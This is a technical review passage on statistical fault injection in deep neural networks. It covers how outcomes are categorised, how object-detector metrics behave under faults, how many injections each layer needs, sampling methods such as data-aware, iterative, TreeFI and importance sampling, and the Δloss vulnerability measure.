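Many studies sort outcomes into more than two categories. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) separates faults that leave the output untouched, faults that change the final scores but not the class, and faults that change the class. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, call these masked faults, safe SDCs and critical SDCs. They add a fourth category, the detectable unrecoverable error (DUE), for runs that crash or hang.

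*HarDNN* counts a fault as masked if the top class stays the same, so it would count as masked what Esposito and colleagues call safe SDCs, where the output changes but the top class doesn't. This difference can reverse a conclusion. Esposito and colleagues tested a protection method called Adaptive Clipper on the small image network MobileNetV2, with faults in the arithmetic units. Critical SDCs fell by 29.43%, but masked faults also fell, by 37.70%, and safe SDCs rose by 39.10%. The method helped if only a changed class matters, but made things worse if any change in the output matters.

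Fault-injection campaigns that compare layers seldom record crashes, because editing a weight or activation in software doesn't send the processor to an illegal memory address. Esposito and colleagues saw no detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs), such as crashes, when they flipped bits in weights, but up to 47.5% of the faults they injected into the registers used by the processor's instructions ended in a DUE.

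### What a mismatch leaves out

A mismatch is a yes-or-no result, so it doesn't measure how bad the new output is. Li and colleagues describe a fault that makes a car's network classify an oncoming truck as a bird, so the car may not brake. That mismatch counts the same as confusing two breeds of dog.

Counting mismatches gives a fault that nearly changes the top class the same score as one that has no effect, although the first would probably have changed the answer on a harder image. Mismatches are also rare, so most injections add little information. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed the change in loss partly for this reason, but they still judge other measures against mismatch, since most applications act on the top class.

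### Detecting objects and steering cars

An object detector returns a list of boxes for each image, each with a class and a confidence, so there is no single top class to compare. One fault can delete some boxes and add hundreds of others.

The usual accuracy score for detectors is average precision. In the version called AP50, a predicted box is correct if its class is right and its overlap with a labelled box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The calculation pools the boxes from all images, sorts them by confidence, and averages the results over the classes. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, found that the score can greatly exaggerate or hide the effect of faults. They tested three detectors with 50,000 random single-bit flips in FP32 on samples of 1,000 images.

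One weight fault per image lowered the AP50 of the detector YOLOv3 on a set of driving images from 89.4% to 34.4%, although the faults corrupted the output for only 3.2% of the images. Those images contained many false boxes with high confidence, which lowered the pooled score. In another detector, Faster R-CNN, activation faults changed AP50 by less than 0.1%, yet 0.7% of the images lost more than 30% of their correct detections. False boxes with low confidence can also leave AP50 almost unchanged, because they fall at the end of the list of boxes sorted by confidence.

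Qutub and colleagues instead count affected images, using a measure they call IVMOD:

$$\text{IVMOD}_{SDC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(FP_i \neq FP_i' \ \text{or}\ FN_i \neq FN_i')\ \text{and no NaN or infinity}\big]$$

$FP_i$ and $FN_i$ are the numbers of false boxes and missed objects on image $i$ in the golden run, and $FP'_i$ and $FN'_i$ are the same counts in the corrupted run. Images with a NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) or an infinity go into a separate DUE rate, because software can easily detect these values. The measure uses both the labels and the golden run, and it counts a fault even if the fault corrects a mistake. It does not count a fault that removes one false box and adds another, because the totals stay the same.

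Across their models, this rate was 0.4% to 1.8% for activation faults and 1.5% to 4.2% for weight faults. *Global Clipper* (2024) applies the idea to transformer-based detectors but counts changed detections, NaNs and infinities together, so 30 affected images out of 100 give a score of 30%. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable. A detector's rate also cannot be compared with a classifier's. Gräfe and colleagues report 4.2% for the detector RetinaNet and 11.8% for the classifier VGG-16, each with one fault per image, but the first figure counts changed sets of boxes and the second changed classes.

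Qutub and colleagues measure severity separately, and the number of false boxes is a poor guide to it. Activation faults that corrupted YOLOv3's output added an average of 333 false boxes on everyday photos and 36 on driving images. But the 36 boxes covered 62.5% of the image, compared with 36.8% for the 333, so the smaller number would be worse for a planner looking for free road. For permanent faults, Qutub and colleagues count false or missing areas only if they persist for about 10 of 15 video frames, or half a second, because object-tracking software can smooth out brief errors.

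Networks that output a number need a tolerance. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), who introduced Ranger in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, give an example from a network that steers a car. The fault-free steering angle was 156.58°, and one fault changed it to −46.47°. With Ranger clamping the values, the same fault gave 156.91°, which they consider close enough to steer safely. Both outputs would count as failures under a tolerance of 0.1°, or if any difference counted, but only the first would fail under a tolerance of 1°. A layer that causes many small errors can therefore rank high or low depending on the tolerance, which has to be based on the vehicle's needs. Generated text is harder to judge, since two different sentences can be equally good answers.

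### Choosing the test images

The chance of a mismatch also depends heavily on the image. Mahmoud and colleagues ran 1,000 injections on each image and compared the number of SDCs with the image's margin in the golden run. For 1,000 randomly chosen images in AlexNet, the Spearman correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that ranking the images by margin gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by SDC count. The confidence of the top class alone gave a weaker correlation of −0.87, probably because a fault has to close the gap between the top class and the runner-up, not just lower the top class's confidence.

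Across seven networks, correctly classified images with a margin below 0.01 had an average SDC rate of 11.9%, compared with under 1% for all images. Rerunning the images with the smallest margins would catch 90% of SDCs while repeating 17% of inferences on average, and 9% in ResNet50. These results come from single-bit flips in INT8. The link between margin and SDC rate may be weaker in unclamped FP32, where an error can be large enough to overcome any margin.

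A small or unlucky choice of images can distort a ranking. Suppose two layers are equally vulnerable, and an engineer tests each on its own 100 images. All the images have an SDC rate of 0.3% except four in the first layer's set, which have tiny margins and a rate of 11.9%. The first layer's expected rate is then 0.76% and the second's is 0.3%. This difference comes entirely from the images, so running more injections on the same ones wouldn't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues criticize earlier studies for using only a handful of images, and they drew theirs at random from a set of 40,000. Using the same images for every layer also removes this error, though the results may still not carry over to other images.

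The test images should also resemble those the system will see in use. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test on the networks' training images. A network is often more confident on those images, so testing on them would probably make every layer look safer than it is. Unfamiliar images tend to have small margins, so a driving network tested only on clear daytime photos could have a much higher mismatch rate in fog. An engineer can include more low-margin images to collect mismatches faster, but then has to weight the results by how common such images are in use.

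## How many injections each layer needs

If an engineer scores injections by mismatch, each one is a trial with two outcomes. Suppose a layer's true mismatch rate is $p$ and the engineer injects $n$ faults chosen at random. The number of mismatches then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin, and the measured rate $\hat p$ is that number divided by $n$. A second campaign with other random faults would give a slightly different rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty:

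$$\hat p \pm t\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The value of $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. At 99% confidence, about 99 in 100 repeated campaigns would produce an interval containing the true rate. The part after the ± sign is the margin of error. For 20 mismatches in 10,000 injections, the measured rate is 0.2% and the 99% margin is about 0.12 percentage points, more than half the rate.

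This interval fails when there are no mismatches, because its margin is zero. A layer with no mismatches in $n$ injections can still have a true rate of up to about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or $4.6/n$ at 99%. A thousand injections with no mismatches therefore show only that the rate is probably below about 0.3% (at 95% confidence) or 0.5% (at 99%).

### The standard formula

Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, turned the interval around to calculate how many faults a campaign needs. They were writing about integrated circuits in general, at a time when researchers routinely injected a random subset of faults without stating how far to trust the result. The formula is

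$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible faults and $e$ is the margin the engineer will accept. For a very large $N$ it reduces to $n = t^2 p(1-p)/e^2$. The rest is the finite-population correction, which lowers $n$ when the sample would be a large part of all the possible faults.

The formula depends on $p$, which the campaign is meant to measure. Campaigns usually set $p = 0.5$, where $p(1-p)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25, so the sample is large enough whatever the true rate is. For 99% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 2.58² × 0.25 / 0.01², or 16,641 injections.

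| Target margin | Confidence | Assumed rate | Injections per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 95% | 50% | 2,401 |
| 1 point | 95% | 50% | 9,604 |
| 1 point | 99% | 50% | 16,641 |
| 0.1 points | 99% | 50% | 1,664,100 |
| 0.1 points | 99% | 1% | about 66,000 |
| 0.02 points | 99% | 0.2% | about 330,000 |

Making the margin of error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many injections. The size of the network hardly matters, since a list of 17 million possible faults needs 16,625 injections for a one-percentage-point margin and a list of 141 million needs 16,639. The correction for the finite number of possible faults only matters for small layers, such as one with 27,648 possible faults, which needs 10,389 injections.

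The first row is common practice. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (2024) describes 95% confidence with a 2% margin as typical.

### Why a one-point margin may not rank the layers

Many layers have mismatch rates below 1%, so a one-point margin can be larger than the rate itself. The actual margin is narrower than planned, because the number of injections was chosen assuming a rate of 50%. A layer with a true rate of 0.2% would produce about 33 mismatches in 16,641 injections, with a 99% margin of about 0.09 points, which is still almost half the rate.

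For ranking, it makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction of the rate. If $r$ is that fraction, then $e = rp$ and the formula for a large population becomes

$$n \approx \frac{t^2(1-p)}{r^2\,p}$$

Estimating a layer's mismatch rate of 0.2% to within 10% of its value at 99% confidence takes about 330,000 injections. These produce about $t^2/r^2$, or roughly 660, mismatches, where $t \approx 2.58$ is the normal critical value for 99% confidence and $r = 0.1$ is the relative error. The number of mismatches needed stays about the same however rare they are, so the engineer can keep injecting until a layer has produced that many, which takes longest in the safest layers.

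Comparing two layers is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. To tell rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each layer needs about

$$n = \frac{t^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing rates of 1.0% and 1.2% at 99% confidence takes about 36,000 injections in each layer. Even then, the campaign would detect the difference only about half the time, because the expected gap is exactly at the threshold for significance. Detecting it nine times out of ten takes about 81,000 injections in each layer. A network with 20 layers also has 190 pairs to compare, so at 99% confidence about two pairs would look different by chance even if all the layers had the same rate.

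Weighting each rate by the layer's share of MACs scales its error by the same factor. In the three-layer example used earlier, layer A (60% of MACs, 0.2% propagation probability) narrowly outranks layer B (10% and 1.0%). Telling these weighted rates apart at 99% confidence would take about 136,000 injections in each layer, because layer A's large MAC share gives more weight to any error in its small rate.

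### Injections that share an image

These calculations all assume that the injections are independent. Mahmoud and colleagues found that images with small margins change class far more often than others, so two injections into the same image are not independent.

Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they interview several people from one household. Their correction is the design effect:

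$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of injections per image and $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between images. Dividing the number of injections by $D$ gives the number of independent injections that would be equally informative.

Suppose 4% of images have a mismatch rate of 11.9% and the rest have 0.3%, so the average is 0.76%. Then $\rho$ is about 0.07. A campaign of 10,000 injections, with 100 on each of 100 images, has a design effect of almost 8 and gives about the same precision as 1,300 independent injections. The choice of images alone produces a 99% margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the average rate.

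The simplest remedy is to draw a new random image for every injection, as Mahmoud and colleagues did when they measured feature maps. This requires an extra golden run for each new image. An engineer who has to reuse images can calculate the margin of error from the spread of the per-image rates, instead of treating every injection as an independent trial.

Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how many permanent weight faults to inject into each layer of a LeNet-like classifier and the object detector Tiny YOLO. For a one-point margin of error at 95% confidence, they needed between 7,128 and 9,604 faults per layer. To save time for more faults, they tested each one on the same small set of images, 37 for the classifier and seven for the detector. One of the seven, a scene with several horses, produced a peak in harmful faults in every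 layer, and in the first layer the increase was about 10%. The one-point margin covers only the choice of faults, and with seven images, the choice of images is probably a larger source of error.

### One sample for the network, or one for each layer

An engineer can also lose precision by sampling faults from the wrong list. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini et al., 2023) compared four sampling plans on ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2, two small networks that sort tiny photos into ten classes. It used stuck-at faults in FP32 weights, with 99% confidence and a one-point margin of error.

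The first plan applies the formula once to the whole network and draws 16,625 faults from a single list. This gives a good estimate of the network's overall rate. But a random draw spreads the faults in proportion to each layer's size, so the first layer of ResNet-20 gets only 27. One critical fault more or less changes that layer's measured rate by 3.7 percentage points.

The second plan applies the formula to each layer separately. The third applies it to each bit position within each layer, still with $p = 0.5$, which makes 640 samples for the 20 layers of ResNet-20. This gives a rate for every bit position, but in the first layer it requires injecting 95% of the possible faults.

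The fourth plan, called data-aware, still samples each layer and bit position separately but replaces $p = 0.5$ with a guess based on the weights. For each bit position, it calculates the average distance a flip moves the stored weights, counting 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 flips in proportion to how often each can happen. It then rescales these distances to run from 0 to 0.5 and uses them as $p$. Low mantissa bits get almost no injections. In the largest layers, the formula assigns about 13,600 of the 16,563 injections to a single bit position.

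| Sampling plan | Injections, ResNet-20 | Average margin per layer, ResNet-20 | Injections, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 points | 16,639 |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 0.19 points | 838,988 |
| Each layer and bit, $p = 0.5$ | 4,885,760 | 0.06 points | 14,894,400 |
| Each layer and bit, data-aware | 207,837 | 0.08 points | 778,951 |
| Every possible fault | 17,174,144 | none | 141,029,376 |

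This study is unusually convincing because Ruospo and colleagues ran the exhaustive campaigns in the last row, testing each fault on all 10,000 test images. This took about 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 for MobileNetV2. The data-aware plan came close to the exhaustive rates in each layer by testing 1.21% of the possible faults in ResNet-20 and 0.55% in MobileNetV2.

The margins for MobileNetV2 are harder to accept. For the plan that samples each layer, with about 15,500 injections per layer, the reported average margin is 0.01 points, but the binomial formula gives about 0.2 points at the network's exhaustive rate of 1.11%. The ResNet-20 figure fits the formula, so it is safer to plan with.

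The whole-network sample can't rank layers because it leaves some of them with a few dozen injections. Ruospo and colleagues give a different reason, arguing that the formula requires every trial to have the same probability of failure, and layers differ. That requirement is stricter than necessary, because a random draw from a mixed list still gives a valid estimate of the average. Sampling by layer also mixes bits with very different failure rates, and it worked well.

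A weakness of the data-aware plan is that its $p$ is a guess about harm, based on how much a fault changes a weight and made without running the network. If a bit is more harmful than that change suggests, it gets too few injections and its real margin of error is wider than the target. The exhaustive check suggests that the guess works for FP32 weights, where the highest exponent bit dominates, but it provides little evidence for INT8, where the bits differ much less.

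The fault model also affects the rates. Exactly half of the 17 million stuck-at faults leave the weight unchanged because the bit already has the stuck value, so the exhaustive rate of 1.16% for ResNet-20 would be twice as high for bit flips.

### When nobody can inject every fault

For larger networks, researchers use a very large sample as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues made 12,288 injections into each feature map of seven ImageNet networks, a total of 855 million, which kept the margin of error at 99% confidence below 0.23 points. They then checked how few injections would reproduce the reference, comparing the cumulative share of vulnerability as they added feature maps in order. Measuring vulnerability by counting mismatches required between 640 and 5,632 injections per feature map to come within 1% of the reference, while measuring it by the change in loss required fewer. VGG19,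 which has very large feature maps, only came within 2.5%.

These numbers are for the distribution as a whole. A single feature map yields too few mismatches to estimate its rate precisely, but a layer yields many more. An average layer of ResNet50 has about 500 feature maps and therefore about six million injections, which would be enough to estimate a mismatch rate of 0.25% to within about 2% of its value.

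### Stopping when the margin is small enough

Setting $p = 0.5$ leads to more injections than necessary when the true rate is near 1%. Researchers can instead use a campaign's first results to decide how many more injections it needs. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues tested this approach in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, using the same two networks and exhaustive results.

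The method starts with $p = 0.5$ and a loose margin, such as five points. After the first batch, it calculates the measured rate and its actual margin. If the margin is still too wide, it uses the measured rate in the sample-size formula, injects the extra faults, and pools all the results. It repeats this until the margin reaches the target.

In the worked example for the whole of ResNet-20, the first batch of 670 faults gave a rate of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 points. Another 206 faults brought the estimate to 1.28% and the margin to 0.98 points, just under the one-point target. The exhaustive rate is 1.16%. Over ten runs, the method needed an average of 980 faults, compared with 16,625 for the one-step plan.

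An earlier iterative method, which other researchers developed for a processor, halves the target margin each round. Ruospo and colleagues instead choose the next margin from a curve. If the measured rate is close to 0 or 1, they go straight to the final target, because a tight margin needs few injections there. If it is near 0.5, they aim for a third of the current margin. This mostly saves rounds. For a margin of 0.01 points on the whole network, their method took three rounds instead of seven but only about 2% fewer injections.

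Sampling each layer separately reduces the number of injections just as much. With a one-point target, the 20 layers of ResNet-20 needed only 15,416 injections in total, or about 770 per layer. At the network's average rate, that would produce about nine critical faults per layer, which is too few to rank the layers. A target of 0.1 points took about 1.1 million injections, and a target of 0.01 points took 14 million, or 81% of all possible faults.

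The paper reports 99.71% fewer injections for MobileNetV2's layers than the 14,894,400 in the plan for each layer and bit. Compared with the 838,988 injections in the plan for each layer, the reduction is 95%, about the same as for ResNet-20.

The iterative method does not always need the fewest injections. Ruospo and colleagues compared two layers of MobileNetV2 with similar failure rates at a target of 0.01 points. The smaller layer has 55,296 possible faults, and every method injected more than 99% of them, so the extra rounds had no benefit. The larger layer has 26 million possible faults, of which the iterative method injected about 24% and the one-step plan 86%. For ResNet-20 at the same target, the data-aware plan needed 11.5 million injections and the iterative method 14 million.

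The stopping rule can also end a campaign too early when the critical-fault rate is very low. If the first batch has no critical faults, the formula gives a margin of zero and the campaign stops. For the tighter targets, the first batch has about 1,850 faults, and a layer with a true rate of 0.15% has about a 6% chance of producing no critical faults in that batch. The campaign would then report a rate of 0% with a margin of zero, although the error is 0.15 points, above the 0.1-point target. Using the $4.6/n$ bound as the margin whenever the count is zero would prevent this.

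### Grouping faults by the value they hit

The data-aware plan treats all values in a layer alike, which matters more for activations than for weights because activations vary more. Bires and colleagues instead group faults by the value they affect. Their method, TreeFI, covers single-bit flips in FP32 and works in five steps.

1. Run the network without faults on the validation images and build a histogram of the values in each layer, grouping values that differ by less than 0.0001. This takes a few seconds, whereas sorting the raw values of a large model can take more than a day.

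2. For each layer and bit position, split the range of values into intervals in which flipping that bit causes a similar change. A regression tree, a simple model that divides a range at the points where a quantity changes most, chooses the boundaries. The trees produced at most about 15 intervals. This step needs no injections, because the size of the change follows from the number format.

3. Give each interval a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the average logarithm of the change, and note from the histogram how often its values occur.

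4. Divide the injections among the intervals.

5. Inject the faults, measure the mismatch rate in each interval, and combine the rates.

The risk score for an interval $k$ is

$$r_k = \sigma\big(s\,(\text{avg\_log}_k - \log_{10}(\gamma\, a_{max}))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, $a_{max}$ is the largest fault-free value in the layer, and $s$ and $\gamma$ are settings. In the main experiments $s$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is often 10. The score is 0.5 when a flip changes the values by about ten times the layer's normal maximum.

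The number of injections in an interval is proportional to

$$W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

where $W_k$ is the share of the layer's values that fall in the interval. The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $r_k$. It is largest at 0.5, so the method spends most on intervals that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict. For a layer whose largest value is 10, the settings above give these results:

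| Average change caused by the flip | Risk score | Square-root term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

Flips that almost certainly do nothing get few injections, and so do flips that almost certainly change the output.

The last step has to undo this uneven sampling. It multiplies each interval's measured rate by the interval's share of the values and adds up the results:

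$$\hat p = \sum_k W_k\,\hat p_k$$

Suppose three intervals hold 90%, 8% and 2% of a layer's values and have mismatch rates of 0%, 5% and 60%. The weighted estimate is 1.6%. A plain average of the three rates would be about 22%.

### How TreeFI compares with injecting everything

Bires and colleagues tested TreeFI on the activations of ResNet8, where they could also inject all 9,437,184 possible faults. They compared it with the data-aware plan and the iterative method from the Ruospo group.

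| Method, ResNet8 activations | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| Data-aware | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 min |

TreeFI found the same most vulnerable bits and layers as the exhaustive campaign. Its average error was lower than that of the other two methods around the most failure-prone layers and the highest exponent bit. Of the 88 combinations of $s$ and $\gamma$ tested, 60 kept every layer and bit within one point of the exhaustive rate, including all those with $s$ of 3 or less.

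The lower error seems to come mostly from the weighting. On the first layers of DeiT-Tiny, a small attention-based image classifier, TreeFI and the data-aware plan gave somewhat different rates. When Bires and colleagues applied TreeFI's weights to the data-aware results, the two agreed. The data-aware sample probably did not match the layer's mix of values, which a truly random sample of activations should do on average without correction. Engineers could therefore improve existing results by reweighting them, without new injections, if they recorded the original value at each fault.

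The savings were greater on bigger models. For DeiT-Small, TreeFI needed 24,254 activation faults and the data-aware plan needed 1,749,489, about 72 times as many. For weights, the data-aware plan needed 6 to 18 times as many faults as TreeFI, a smaller gap because weights vary less. Bires and colleagues did not check either result against exhaustive injection. For weights, they compared TreeFI only with the other two sampling methods, and the estimates differed by less than 0.05 points.

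### Weighting individual faults

TreeFI samples some groups of values more heavily than others, while importance sampling gives each individual fault its own chance of being drawn. To keep the estimate fair, the engineer divides each result by how much the fault was over-sampled. If a fault was ten times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample, its mismatch counts as a tenth.

Tyagi and colleagues used this approach because hardware faults don't hit all values equally often. They simulated the small classifier LeNet-5 on NVDLA, an open accelerator design, and found that a value in the last layer was about a hundred times less likely to be hit than one in the earlier layers. Layers that take longer to run keep their values in the hardware for longer. A uniform sample puts many injections into values that faults rarely reach, so its estimate of accuracy under faults converges slowly.

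The ideal chance of sampling a fault is proportional to the fault's probability multiplied by the network's accuracy with that fault. That accuracy is known only after running the injection, so Tyagi and colleagues approximated it using rules of thumb about neural networks. Their method needed several orders of magnitude fewer samples than uniform sampling.

*ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) instead uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each value and each bit, to pick out the faults most likely to be critical. Up to 60% of its first 100 or so injections caused errors, as much as 15 times the share under uniform sampling. Like BinFI's binary search for critical bits, this method is useful for finding dangerous faults or training a network to withstand them. An engineer can use its results to estimate a layer's mismatch rate only after correcting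 for the uneven sampling.

### What a one-point target means for low rates

TreeFI's target is to estimate the critical fault rate for each layer and bit position to within one percentage point at 99% confidence. If the true rate is below 1%, as it is for most bit positions, an estimate of zero meets that target without any injections. In the exhaustive ResNet-20 campaign on weights, the lowest 20 bits caused no critical faults, and only the highest exponent bit had a rate far from zero. Coming within one point of the exhaustive rate is therefore a strong test only for the few bits whose faults are often critical.

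For unclamped FP32, this may be good enough to rank layers. A layer's rate is the average over its 32 bits, so an error of one point in the highest exponent bit's rate changes the layer's rate by only about 0.03 points. Nearly all the differences between layers come from that bit, and its rate is high enough to measure well.

The case is weaker for INT8 and for systems that clamp activations to their normal range, because no single bit dominates as heavily and the mismatch rate for a whole network is often a fraction of a percent. If the estimated rate for one of INT8's eight bits is off by one percentage point, the layer's rate is off by 0.125 points, half of the 0.25% estimated for ResNet50. Bires and colleagues expect TreeFI to work with other number formats but have only tested it with FP32.

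An engineer could keep TreeFI's intervals and its way of dividing the injections but set the total by a relative margin, though this would take far more injections. Tightening the target on ResNet8 from one point to 0.1 points would multiply the injections by about 100, to roughly 3.5 million before the finite-population correction, out of 9.4 million possible faults. Running the one-point campaign first and then using the tighter target only for layers whose intervals overlap would take fewer injections, since a layer that is clearly the worst or clearly harmless doesn't need a more precise rate.

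## Using the change in loss instead of counting changed outputs

A mismatch count ignores near misses, so in *HarDNN* (2020) Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a score that takes them into account. They called it Δloss, the average change in cross-entropy loss:

$$\Delta\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|L_{golden} - L_i\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of injections into a component, $L_i$ is the loss after the $i$-th injection, and $L_{golden}$ is the loss of the golden run on the same image. A larger average means a more vulnerable component. Δloss replaces the propagation probability, so the engineer still multiplies it by the component's share of MACs.

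Their example is a picture of a car that the network classifies correctly with 83% confidence.

| Run | "Car" | "Truck" | Mismatch | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 83% | 11% | | 0.18 | |
| First fault | 58% | 36% | No | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Second fault | 11% | 83% | Yes | 2.21 | 2.03 |

The fault-free loss is actually 0.186, so the last change is closer to 2.02. A mismatch count scores the first fault 0 and the second 1, while Δloss gives the first about a sixth of the weight of the second.

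Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so the change for one injection simplifies to

$$\left|L_{golden} - L_i\right| = \left|\ln\frac{p_{golden}}{p_i}\right|$$

where $p$ is that probability. Halving it always changes the loss by 0.69, whether it falls from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. What happens to the other classes makes no difference. Suppose a fault leaves "car" at 45% but raises "truck" from 30% to 50% by taking probability from the remaining classes. The top class changes, and the loss doesn't move at all. Exact cases like this must be rare, but they show that Δloss is not simply a finer version of the mismatch count.

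Mahmoud and colleagues injected faults only on images that the network classifies correctly, so the class they tracked was always the network's fault-free answer. On a misclassified image, the formula would track a class that the network hadn't chosen. An engineer could include those images by measuring the loss against the fault-free run's top class instead of the label, though the published tests don't cover that variant.

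### How a masked fault adds information

Δloss has an advantage over counting changed outputs because it also reflects faults that change the final scores but not the top class. A fault that a rectifier or pooling step erases completely adds nothing to either measure.

The standard error of an average is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual results and $n$ is the number of injections. To estimate an average $m$ to within a fraction $r$ of its value, a campaign needs about

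$$n \approx \frac{t^2}{r^2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{m^2}$$

where $t$ again depends on the confidence level. For mismatches, $s^2/m^2$ equals $(1-p)/p$, which gives the sample-size formula for rare events from the previous section. At a mismatch rate of 0.25%, that ratio is about 400. If the loss changes in the same layer have a standard deviation five times their average, their ratio is 25, and Δloss needs a sixteenth as many injections for the same relative precision.

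The saving therefore depends on how widely the loss changes vary. If a few of them are very large, $s$ grows and the advantage can disappear. The formula also means that the usual binomial margins of error don't apply to Δloss, so an engineer has to calculate the margin from the loss changes themselves.

Recording Δloss takes almost no extra time, because one run of the network gives both the top class and the loss. Using Δloss saves time only because the campaign can stop after fewer injections. Mahmoud and colleagues reported that a ResNet50 campaign with about 2,000 injections per feature map took 35.5 hours on one GPU with either measure.

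### The convergence experiment

Mahmoud and colleagues' 2021 paper tested how much sooner vulnerability estimates converge with Δloss than with mismatch counts. The reference was the campaign described earlier, which injected 12,288 INT8 bit flips into each feature map of seven ImageNet networks (855 million in all). They then estimated vulnerability from smaller samples, starting at 64 injections per feature map, once with mismatches and once with Δloss. The table gives the number of injections per feature map each method needed to come within 1% of the reference.

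| Network | Mismatch | Δloss | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2,560 | 896 | 2.9 |
| GoogleNet | 5,632 | 1,536 | 3.7 |
| MobileNet | 640 | 128 | 5.0 |
| ResNet50 | 3,584 | 384 | 9.4 |
| ShuffleNet | 1,664 | 1,280 | 1.3 |
| SqueezeNet | 3,072 | 896 | 3.4 |
| VGG19 (within 2.5%) | 2,560 | 1,536 | 1.7 |
| Geometric mean | 2,382 | 738 | 3.2 |

For ResNet50, the smaller sample cuts the campaign from 95 million injections to 10 million. At the speed measured earlier, that would take about 7 hours instead of 62. For ShuffleNet, the saving is less than a quarter. The average speed-up of 3.2 includes VGG19, which had an easier target. Without it, the average is about 3.6.

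The comparison probably understates the advantage of Δloss. The total of 855 million injections is exactly 12,288 times the number of feature maps in the seven networks, so the smaller samples seem to come from the reference campaign itself. An estimate based on mismatches would then have to match the reference perfectly once it used all the injections, because it would be the same count, while an estimate based on Δloss might still differ.

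The MAC shares, by contrast, make the two measures look more alike. Both estimates multiply their results by the same shares, so they would agree somewhat even if the injections were uninformative. The effect is probably strongest in MobileNet, whose feature maps differ greatly in size. Mahmoud and colleagues note that its larger feature maps dominate the total, and both measures converged fastest on this network.

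VGG19 is the exception, because Δloss levelled off about 2.5% away from the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the reference may be too noisy because VGG19's feature maps are so large. They average about 2,700 activations each, compared with roughly 240 to 660 in the other networks. But the number of possible faults hardly affects the precision of a random sample, as the sample-size formula showed. A low mismatch rate could still make the reference noisy, so their explanation may be partly right. Δloss and mismatch may also rank some of VGG19's feature maps differently, in which case more injections wouldn't close the gap. Comparing two halves of the reference campaign would show how much of the 2.5% is noise.

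### What "within 1%" measures

The 1% in these results is not an error in any feature map's mismatch rate. It is the average distance between two curves, which Mahmoud and colleagues call a Manhattan distance. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Sort the feature maps from most to least vulnerable according to the reference. Add up their relative vulnerabilities in that order, which gives a curve that climbs to 100%.

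2. Sort the same feature maps by the cheaper estimate.

3. Add up the reference vulnerabilities again, but in this second order. The new curve climbs more slowly wherever the estimate has put a less vulnerable feature map too early.

4. Take the gap between the curves at each position in the list and average the gaps.

In symbols, with $M$ feature maps and $C(k)$ as the share of vulnerability covered by the first $k$ of them,

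$$d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left|C_{est}(k) - C_{ref}(k)\right|$$

If the order were random, the second curve would on average be a straight line. *HarDNN* reports that 30% of the feature maps account for about 76% of the vulnerability, which implies that a random order would give a distance of about 23% or more. A distance of 1% is therefore much better than guessing.

But swapping two individual feature maps in an estimate changes the measure very little. ResNet50 has 26,560 feature maps. Suppose the most vulnerable one has 0.1% of the total vulnerability and the thousandth most vulnerable has 0.01%. Swapping them would raise the distance by about 0.003 percentage points, roughly 1/300 of the 1% allowance.

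Two common alternatives are stricter about order. Kendall's tau is the share of component pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the reference's $k$ most vulnerable components that also appear in the estimate's top $k$. The measures can disagree sharply, as they do for two invented four-layer networks.

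| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True shares of vulnerability | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 26%, 25.5%, 24.5%, 24% |
| Mistake in the estimate | Swaps the top two layers | Reverses the whole order |
| Average distance between curves | 2.5 points | 1.75 points |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | −1 |
| Top-two overlap | 100% | 0% |

The estimate for network 2 is better by curve distance, even though it puts every pair of layers in the wrong order. This is reasonable for deciding what to protect, because the mistakes in network 2 matter less. An engineer who duplicated the wrong two layers of network 2 would cover 48.5% of the vulnerability instead of 51.5%, while an engineer who could protect only one layer of network 1 and chose the wrong one would cover 30% instead of 40%.

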